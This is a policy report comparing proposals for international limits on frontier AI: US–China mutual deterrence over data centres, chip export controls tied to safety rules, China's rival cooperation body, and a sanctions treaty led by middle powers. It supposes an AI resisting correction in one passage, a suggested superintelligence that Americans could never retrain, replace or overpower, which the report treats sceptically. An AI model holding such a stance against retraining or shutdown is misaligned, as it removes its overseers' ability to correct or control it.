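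Some invented numbers show when that bet would be worth making. Suppose that losing its new data centres would do a country 10 units of harm, and that domination by its rival would do 100. It should destroy the rival's chips once it thinks the rival's project has more than a 10% chance of leading to domination. If its economy comes to depend so heavily on AI that losing the data centres would do 40 units of harm, it should accept a risk of up to 40%. Kokotajlo expects this dependence to grow and argues that it will give both countries a stronger reason each year to keep the deal. Greater dependence would also let each country break the deal more seriously before the other responded.

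Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail in this way. A future American president might announce that US companies had found a safe path to superintelligence and let them build it. Other governments might think this was probably true and not dare to respond. He thinks even this would be better than the present race, because everyone would have had years to examine the evidence. That seems right, but the improvement would come from the delay and the published research, with little contribution from the threat.

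A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that governments wouldn't know when to carry out the threat. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but no equally clear sign would show that an AI project has become dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American one did, Beijing might gain by causing the destruction of both countries' data centres.

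Friedman fears that such vulnerable sites would invite pre-emptive attacks, or that a government might destroy them during a false alarm. The worry about pre-emption seems overstated for the codes. A country whose chips had been disabled could still withhold codes from its rival, so neither would gain by acting first. Seizing data centres is riskier, because whoever moved first might capture working chips. A government that expected to lose its data centres might use them in a last rush to build superintelligence.

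Davidson would stop countries from building new data centres and let algorithms improve instead. If that deal collapsed, nobody would have a stockpile of new chips to race with, and building one would take time, so the parties would have much less need to threaten each other's hardware. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks safer kinds of AI may need more computing power. Davidson's version would give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

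### What the host countries would accept

Mongolia and Canada would have to accept enormous foreign data centres, knowing that Chinese or American troops might one day seize them. In the scenario, they agree in return for jobs and a place in the AI economy. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that Canadians might protest, Kokotajlo answered that the two powers could pick another country.

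He expects several countries to volunteer to host the data centres. A host could ask for money, access to the research or part ownership of the data centres. It could also destroy them, since they would be on its territory. Mongolia has no AI industry, so hosting would give it influence over the United States that it could hardly get any other way.

Friedman objects that the plan uses Canada and Mongolia for their location without regard for their sovereignty. Seeking volunteers partly answers this, since no particular country would have to host. But the arrangement works only if the host is too weak to keep the neighbouring power out. If a later Mongolian government changed its mind, it might be unable to stop Chinese troops from entering. Hosts would therefore consent freely at the start but might be unable to withdraw that consent later.

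The plan is less detailed about how other countries would join. Kokotajlo says the United States and China would consult them from the start and bring most major countries into a "Consortium" within a year or two. He admits the scenario is vague about how much power each country would have. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

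Alexander also writes that the companies that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This underrates Taiwan, whose cooperation the two powers would need from the start. Friedman expects Taiwan and the other suppliers to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and money.

### Disputes settled by bargaining power

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it would make safety tests done before release worthless. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, the scenario's countries ban a training practice everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it is unsafe.

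Plan A's decisions are therefore openly not neutral, even though its bans apply to everyone. Each country's weight in those decisions also changes with its power. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be nine times bigger than the Chinese one after ten years. The plan would confine such growth to monitored zones, but the parties would have to negotiate those limits in the same unequal way.

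The critical essay's main objection is that Plan A has detailed arrangements for watching a rival and destroying its chips, but no procedure to follow in between. Countries usually sign agreements to narrow what they can bargain over. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for instance, is supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. The critic asks whether Plan A would instead have countries go through regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

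The critic also doubts that anyone could easily fill the gap, since a procedure that suited either Washington or Beijing would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The two could deadlock if only they voted, and neither would want others to have the deciding vote. The earlier version of MIRI's treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It*, had the second problem. Its Article IV would have let two thirds of a 15-member council authorise exceptions to the training limits even if the United States and China both objected.

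One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author argued that even without one, open research and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing at all. Governments now face a vague danger from AI, the critic said, but under Plan A they would knowingly put their economies at the mercy of their greatest rival.

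The author is probably right that governments would argue better if they could see what everyone was training. But this helps only if they join, and the critic's point about joining is strong. Friedman suggests outside arbitration and notice periods, which wouldn't require the two powers to agree on who has the last word. For example, each power could be required to wait a fixed time before cutting off the other's codes. This would favour neither country and would reduce the danger of a false alarm. But the wait would have to be short if a race might last only five weeks.

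Settling disputes by power also leaves other countries exposed when the two strongest agree. In one of the project's war games, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Europe and others tried to stop them but had little success.

### Does the side that is falling behind want a deal more?

Under Plan A, Chinese developers would see how American companies build their best models and would have time to catch up. Friedman argues that these benefits would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can't solve this problem, because it doesn't change how the two countries divide the benefits.

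Kokotajlo proposes a deal in which the United States would give up its lead in algorithms and lock in its lead in compute. He thinks the concession is smaller than it looks, because China is probably getting American methods through spying anyway. Under a common ceiling on capability, the two countries would have AI systems of similar quality, but the United States, with about seven times as much compute, could run many more of them. This compromise is at least possible, so Friedman's two options aren't the only ones. But China would have little reason to accept it if it expected to close the hardware gap by itself.

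Kokotajlo argues that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one, since a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. He expects China to become interested once it realises that it won't catch up. He thinks Chinese leaders now probably worry little about losing control of AI and believe their position will improve with time.

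Simple arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's claim but also shows its limits. Suppose winning a race is worth 100 and a tie under the deal is worth 50 to each country. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, which reduces the value of the deal to 42.5. (The other numbers are invented.) If the leader has a 70% chance of winning a safe race, the follower can expect at most 30 from racing, so it prefers the deal however safe it thinks a race would be. The leader can expect 70 from a safe race, so it prefers the deal only if it thinks a race has more than a 39% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, that figure rises to 53%.

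A wider gap therefore makes the follower more eager for a deal and the leader harder to persuade, and a deal needs both. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. An American government that agreed with him would have good reason to sign even with a large lead, but the present one gives little indication that it agrees.

China's interest is uncertain too. The critical essay lists batteries, industrial robots and electricity among the many fields China leads, and argues that an eight-month gap in AI is unlikely to persuade such a confident country to accept one of the most invasive deals in history. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI that they controlled.

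In the project's roughly 100 war games, players representing the two countries often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after an AI system had escaped control, when it was too late. This is weak evidence because players aren't governments, but it suggests that a scare that affects both sides may be more likely to produce a deal than one side's fear of losing.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He thinks Beijing would take the request more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. He also expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which copy many of their ideas. The United States would have to give up part of its lead before it got anything in return, but neither country would need to put its data centres within the other's reach.

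## Could a regime led by the United States and its allies work without China?

MIRI's draft and Plan A both need China's agreement to start. The United States and its allies could start sooner by regulating their own developers and selling advanced chips only to countries with similar rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how such a regime might grow.

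### Chips in exchange for rules

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions and expects them to take years or decades to build. The first is national regulation of training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would at first only have to notify their government of a run, but might later need its approval. Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a chip busy training a model might not reply in time. If a company refused oversight, governments could stop it from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

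An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules, monitor developers and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Belfield proposes building it from the network of government testing institutes formed after the Seoul summit. That network began with the United States, nine friendly countries and the EU.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to seek the agency's approval, because only countries whose regulation it had certified could import the most advanced chips. The parties would register each chip and track it from owner to owner, with random audits. Belfield borrows the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but thinks chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between six and 59 for each item that nuclear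 suppliers control.

Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models in a joint project, which would eventually absorb their separate projects. Belfield thinks this would be safer and less adversarial than projects run by single companies or states. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase.

The design does not bar China by name. Belfield counts China among the places that already regulate frontier AI, and it could import chips like any other country if it were certified. But China would have to apply for certification under standards written by its rivals and trust the United States to keep selling it chips. Even if the rules were the same for every country, the decisions might not be neutral.

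### Which countries could refuse?

Suppose a country gains V from imported chips, loses K by accepting the rules, and could get D by staying out and relying on its own factories, smugglers or another supplier. It joins if V − K is at least D. With invented values of 10 for V and 4 for K, a country with no other source of chips gains 6 by joining, while a country whose alternatives are worth 7 does better by refusing.

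Malaysia or Brazil, which might want large data centres but make no advanced chips, would lose a lot by refusing to join. They could join without any threat of force and still wish the regime didn't exist, as Gruber argues can happen when powerful states go ahead without others. A very poor country with no plans for such data centres would lose little by refusing, but its refusal would hardly affect frontier AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could influence the regime by refusing, because the controls depend on their companies.

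China has better alternatives than any other country outside the alliance, so an offer of access to chips is least likely to win its consent, even though its consent would reduce the danger most. The offer works best on countries that couldn't build frontier AI on their own.

Other countries' alternatives to American chips depend partly on what China can sell them. At present that is probably not much, because Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. The United States should therefore keep its leverage over third countries for some years, even if it loses its leverage over China.

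### What Washington has built so far

The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped sales to most countries (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). The Trump administration dropped the caps and made deals instead, including one that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

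The United States widened its controls again in November 2026, partly to cover the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a data centre abroad needs a licence if it gives "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that advanced AI chips now need a licence to go to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the US government thinks that buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore need a US licence to equip a data centre in São Paulo when a qualifying American competitor in the same city does not.

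Four days earlier, the United States and its partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI technology and its supply chains. The ten signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The first reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), gave the number as nine. The day after the signing, the US government filed the new licence requirement, which covers Singapore even though it had signed.

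The signers promised to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer, depend less on single suppliers, and set up five working groups. The text doesn't mention China. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the agreement creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signers have no common list of controlled technologies. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the ten signers, although US officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards.

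The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. One of its projects resembles Belfield's chip tracking. The US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money by mid-November.

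Membership in Pax Silica has been voluntary in the sense that nobody threatened force, but it is contentious even in allied countries. French critics have called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Euronews (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

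These arrangements lack the central part of Belfield's plan, under which countries get access to chips by meeting a safety standard. Brazil, for example, can't escape the licence requirement by regulating frontier training well. Countries seem to get access in other ways. Washington relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline published with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. So a government that wants chips has more reason to please Washington than to make its developers careful.

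### Have the controls held China back?

Those who think the controls work can point to China's shortage of hardware. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's head, has said that his company never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan quotes this as evidence that compute still matters despite DeepSeek's efficient methods.

Some chips also get past the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises figures from the chip research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s, if each uses around 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips but within its range. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes'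 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The evidence from the models is less clear. In July 2025, Egan expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took hold. By late 2026 it had neither clearly widened nor closed. Supporters of the controls can argue that it would have closed without them, while opponents can argue that four years of restrictions produced no visible growth in the American lead.

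A rough calculation made for this report modestly supports the supporters' case. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, and Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. If both trends hold in both countries, and each uses its chips equally well, China, with a seventh of the United States' compute, should be about ten months behind. That is close to the measured gap of six to nine months, although copying and rented chips have helped Chinese developers, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

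By the same arithmetic, further restrictions would add little. Halving China's relative compute again would set it back only about another three and a half months. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, ending smuggling entirely would set it back about two months. The rule on renting might do somewhat more, but it is too early to measure its effect because data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, and that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China.

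Belfield's case for chip controls assumes that leadership in AI will continue to depend on compute. By 2030, Belfield writes, a single training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, on tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A country couldn't smuggle in that many chips. If algorithms mattered more than Belfield assumes, cutting a country off from chips would matter less, and Belfield accepts that the whole design would then be less attractive.

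InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think China could lead in large language models by 2030 despite the controls. But they also expect the United States to keep its advantage in the most powerful base models, the models a frontier agreement would cover.

### China's rival offer

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. By November it had 38 founding members, according to a report of a Chinese foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so.

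Most members of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation China unveiled, are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, any state may join and a council of members will make the decisions, but the organisation still had to settle its leadership after the signing. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation and support for the UN's work on AI. It has no plan to limit frontier training, so for now it competes with the American bloc more for members and influence than over safety rules.

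The organisation looks more neutral than Pax Silica because its founding agreement excludes nobody. But its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China is far ahead of the other members in AI. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the standards together or adopt Chinese ones.

The organisation has so far offered poorer countries modest help. When he announced it, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Renmin University of China (2026). If only the 37 other founding members shared the training places, each would get about 27 a year. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, which would be more expensive. China can partly meet the request for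 models with free or cheap open ones, but it can't easily provide computing power while its own developers are short of chips. Kendra Schaefer, a China analyst, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that rising training costs may also push Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models.

Some governments are trying to work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan was a founding member of WAICO and was also due to join Pax Silica in June. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined WAICO in July, and in November the United States put five countries, including these three, under licence requirements. The official reason was the risk of diversion, and there is no sign that the United States was punishing them for joining. Still, Egan had urged Washington to draw Brazil closer through a tailored partnership, and the new rule gives Brazil another reason to want a second supplier.

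### What a lead can buy

Critics of a partisan regime argue that it drives the excluded power to build its own chips, which ends the leverage others had from controlling the supply. China has put close to $100 billion into its state chip fund, and Huawei showed a large new AI computing system at the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO. Egan wants the United States to keep its lead but also warns that too many restrictions may alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

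The controls can't explain all of this effort, because China set up the fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. They also slow it by denying Chinese factories foreign chipmaking machines. So far, China has gained more motive to make its own chips than ability to do so. That could change over a decade, and a safety regime that relied on withholding chips would then permanently lose its leverage over China.

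Defenders reply that a lead gives the United States time, but it can use that time only once. If American developers used a ten-month lead to pause for safety work, Chinese developers would catch up by the end of the pause. If they kept racing to preserve the lead, they would gain no time for safety. Without China, the allies could require testing and better security from their own developers, but they could not hold those developers to a fixed cap for much longer than the length of the lead.

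Exclusion delays smaller states for longer. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a country with a hundredth of the compute a dangerous model needs today would have enough in about four and a half years, without buying another chip. That delay is useful if governments prepare for the time when such countries can build these models.

A lead might also give the United States bargaining strength, but only if it is willing to trade some of that lead away. Belfield's design offers chips to countries that regulate well. Current American policy doesn't offer China this, so Beijing can't improve its access to chips by restraining its developers. In the invented example above, China would accept the offer while its own chips were worth 3 to it and refuse once they were worth 7. Washington should therefore make the offer soon if Chinese production is catching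 up, but can wait if Huawei is falling further behind. Even then, Chinese leaders who expect their position to improve may still refuse.

The joint allied project could make such a bargain harder. China would see its rivals pooling their best researchers and hardware while denying it chips, even though Belfield calls the project non-adversarial. That might look like a bid for a decisive advantage, which Patell and Guest think could prompt a preventive war. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project has absorbed the allies' other frontier work, when China would have the most to fear from it. Talks with China about inspection and limits would probably have to begin before the allies combined their projects.

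## Could weaker states bring the strongest ones into an agreement?

In each of the plans described so far, the United States moves first, alone or with China. In late 2025, the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed a treaty that middle powers could start without either country. Middle powers are states with economic or technical weight but no leading frontier AI programme. The treaty's members would try to stop anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence.

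### What a middle power can expect without a treaty

The case for the treaty starts with how poor the alternatives look for middle powers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, by the same authors, predicts that the best AI systems will eventually take over most AI research. The leading state's advantage would then grow until no other state could resist it. Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race, and few could even slow it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but the superpowers would probably replace these supplies within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to specify which step in AI research would trigger an attack.

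The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope its ally wins. Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses such full alignment as a real option that offers guaranteed access to AI, preferential treatment, security and lower costs.

The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war on the way. If a government put the chances of these at 60%, 70% and 80% (invented figures), the wager would have about a one-in-three chance of success. Even if it succeeded, the ally could not stop its patron from later ignoring its sovereignty.

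The argument is weaker if AI progress levels off before AI systems can do most AI research. Siding with a superpower would then look more like an ordinary alliance, in which the junior partner can still bargain. According to the paper, middle powers would probably still lose some leverage as foreign companies automate more of their economies.

### How the treaty would apply pressure

Signing would place little burden on a government at first, because the treaty would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a government that signed would mainly be showing others that it was willing to take part.

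Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. An outsider that crossed the early lines would face tighter export controls or targeted sanctions. Crossing later ones would bring broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence.

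The penalties are meant to push outsiders into accepting limits and inspection. The treaty would rely on a separate set of rules for both, such as Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft depends on American and Chinese inspectors, so a coalition without either country would have to find its own inspectors.

The founding members would join freely, since nobody would yet have the means to pressure them. Members would then put economic pressure on outsiders, as under the Montreal Protocol, and in the extreme case threaten force, but here weaker states would be pressuring stronger ones. The red lines would be the same for every state, but only the United States and China are close to crossing them. Members have little frontier AI to give up, and their main sacrifice would be trade with the two largest economies.

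### A coalition large enough to start

The European Union and India would be enough on their own. The table uses the IMF's 2026 projections of GDP at market exchange rates and the 2025 population shares in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Some population figures are minimums because the appendix gives figures for the euro area but not the whole EU.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the treaty start? |
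|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21.0% | at least 22.7% | Yes |
| EU and India, without the Netherlands | 19.9% | over 22% | No |
| EU, India, Japan, UK, Canada and South Korea | 31.4% | at least 25.6% | Yes |
| All advanced economies except the US | 32.5% | 9.6% | No |
| The same, plus Latin America and the Caribbean | 38.9% | 17.7% | No |

Rich countries would find the population test harder to meet. Without India, all the rich countries except the United States would still need something like most of sub-Saharan Africa to join them. India could therefore demand large concessions in return for signing.

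The thresholds measure size, which is a poor guide to leverage over AI. The EU would bring ASML's lithography machines to the smallest coalition, but TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers would be outside it and could keep making chips for American companies with the equipment they already have. The United States produces 25.5% of world GDP and China 16.8%, so together they have twice the coalition's output. The larger group in the third row would have a bigger economy than the United States and control more of the supply chain.

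### The first superpower to join

The treaty is expected to grow after it takes effect, because each new member would add to the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually one superpower would see that it could badly weaken its rival by joining. The rival, as the last holdout, would then face isolation from the rest of the world and give in.

Voluntary agreements started by middle powers can lose support over time. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports on a series of summits on military AI that middle powers started. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's text in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second, but China did not. By February 2026, only 40 had endorsed the third, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of these texts imposed trade penalties, so they don't test the treaty's main mechanism.

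The plan depends most on the first superpower joining. Middle powers might form a coalition for many reasons, and a holdout facing everyone else might well give in. But the first superpower to join would have to stop its own frontier work while its rival was still racing, and trust the coalition to stop the rival in time.

Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how confident the first superpower to join would have to be that its rival would follow. Racing is worth 1.0 to each superpower, a pause by both is worth 2.5, and waiting while the other advances is worth 0.6. If the first to join thinks its rival will follow with probability s, joining is worth 2.5s + 0.6(1 − s), which is better than racing when s is above about 21%. If sanctions lowered the value of racing to 0.7, the threshold would fall to about 5%. This is a new calculation and ignores monitoring costs.

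A superpower that thought it was winning would be much harder to persuade. If it valued the race at 2.0, it would have to be 74% sure that its rival would follow, and the same sanctions would lower that threshold only to 58%. The treaty would therefore work best on a government already worried about a race.

The treaty has one advantage over the other proposals. A large enough coalition of middle powers could in principle penalise both superpowers, which works better in Gan's game than pressing only the follower. The treaty's controls on chipmaking equipment would probably hurt the United States more than China, which already can't buy much of it. But the United States also has more ways to retaliate.

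### Picking off the members

When the treaty was presented online, a commenter objected that the United States could avoid confronting the whole coalition by pressing members one at a time and rewarding those that left early. Leicht makes a similar point in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calling the plan an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would offer any member great rewards for defecting.

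The United States has used such pressure before, when European countries taxed digital services, which American companies dominate, and it threatened tariffs on any country that kept its tax. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, cites this case but argues that a group is harder to stop than a single country, as when the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Leicht is more skeptical of the AI Act, since the EU has delayed enforcement several times and may not dare to enforce any part that seriously burdens American developers.

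States can now also exert pressure by restricting access to AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that attackers would still have models nearly as good during such a cut-off, so a state could lose the best tools for its defence while facing strong attacks. The treaty's own limits on importing AI services would expose its members to some of the same danger.

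One of the treaty's authors called the objection a good point and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. The author said governments would ultimately need to believe deeply in the danger, because a country would be hard to tempt away if its leaders thought that even the best outcome of the race was an American superintelligence dismantling their state.

This is probably true of such a country, but few governments seem to hold that view. Even the twenty leaders behind the September 2026 call on frontier AI didn't ask for a ban. Heavy exit penalties would also deter states from joining, especially the first superpower. Joining would be a fairly small risk if it could leave and restart its programme quickly, but otherwise it would have to depend on a coalition of weaker states for its security.

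Early signatories would be especially exposed to retaliation, because the treaty spreads it among members only after taking effect. Before then, the United States could press each signatory separately. The United States could stop the coalition of the EU and India from starting by winning over just the Netherlands.

Joint technology controls have been hard to maintain even with a superpower in charge. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. It also finds that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The middle-power treaty would widen its controls at every red line, with no superpower to keep the members together.

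### When victory looks near

The paper acknowledges that economic penalties may fail if the treaty comes late. A superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Even complete isolation might not stop it, in which case members would need what the paper calls more extreme measures.

One author doubts that states would act quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. The author hopes that in the worse scenarios, economic measures would at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a stronger military deterrent. But even with a right of self-defence in the treaty, the superpowers would still have nuclear weapons, and in an earlier paper the authors called nuclear threats over AI research a shaky deterrent.

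The proposal therefore assumes that middle powers will fall hopelessly behind but can unite while their trade still matters. By June 2026, ControlAI's founder was also trying another route. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban, with export controls and sanctions for countries that stay out. This would bring in the first superpower from the start, but someone would still have to persuade it to join.

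### Trading support for guarantees

Other proposals for middle powers do not call for a halt. In a 2026 post, the research group Forethought advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It also advises middle powers against trying to build their own frontier models. The post assumes an extreme gap between countries, in which the United States might eventually produce 99% of world GDP.

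This resembles the Vassal's Wager, except that the allies would bargain before the race was over. They could host secure data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and use so much American AI that cutting the allies off would be expensive. If Washington still refused them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The strength of that threat depends on how well Chinese models could replace American ones. With Chinese models six to nine months behind, switching would be painful but possible, whereas a gap of several years would make the threat nearly useless.

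A superpower that had already won might break its promises. Forethought therefore suggests that the allies demand kill switches on American data centres, and later a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush them. It concedes that this refusal would protect them only if Americans could never retrain, replace or overpower the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI. Few American governments would agree to that. The allies might also ask for a slowdown, but Forethought thinks the United States might refuse if American leaders saw little risk of losing control of AI.

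### Building a joint model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic about catching up. It argues that middle powers could reach the frontier together if they pooled computing power, data and researchers. Of the hundred most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American laboratories, so the project would have to attract many of them back.

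Hardware is the bigger problem. In October 2025, by the blueprint's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Huawei's single data centre at Horinger. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, all of them together could complete a run the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in about two and a half months. But frontier training compute doubles every six months. By December 2026 a frontier run would take the same chips about 17 months. (Both times are new calculations.)

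A joint project would therefore need to keep buying hardware, much of it American. The blueprint counted on five large European centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but the European Commission did not invite bids for such centres until July 2026. The blueprint says that much more investment is probably necessary, and expresses hope that better algorithms and a focus on reliability will make up for some of the gap. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht also wants middle powers to build frontier models together, despite his doubts about the treaty.

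If the project succeeded, the United States and China could no longer agree on an effective cap by themselves, which would give middle powers a strong claim to a seat in the negotiations. But success would also add another competitor to the race, and an agreement would then have to satisfy three parties, including one that had just spent billions of dollars to catch up.

### Buying from one another

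Brookings assumes middle powers can't match the superpowers across the whole AI industry, but can stay strong in parts of it. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea make binding commitments to buy AI for public services from one another's suppliers. The suppliers could then borrow against reliable income and collect data from real use. Brookings would focus these purchases on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care more about security and legal control than price.

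This wouldn't stop a training run in California or Beijing, but it might make a middle power harder to coerce, and so freer to refuse a bad agreement or support a good one. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. The middle-power treaty would also use the three economies' hold on chip equipment and memory as a weapon, which Brookings warns against because it would provoke the confrontation Brookings wants to avoid.

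Washington may object even to the milder plan. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter under which countries could not combine membership in Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter, and its main target was probably China's AI organisation. But the wording doesn't mention China, and Brookings thinks it could extend to a separate effort by middle powers. A treaty designed to impose sanctions on the United States would conflict far more directly with Pax Silica, to which the EU already belongs.
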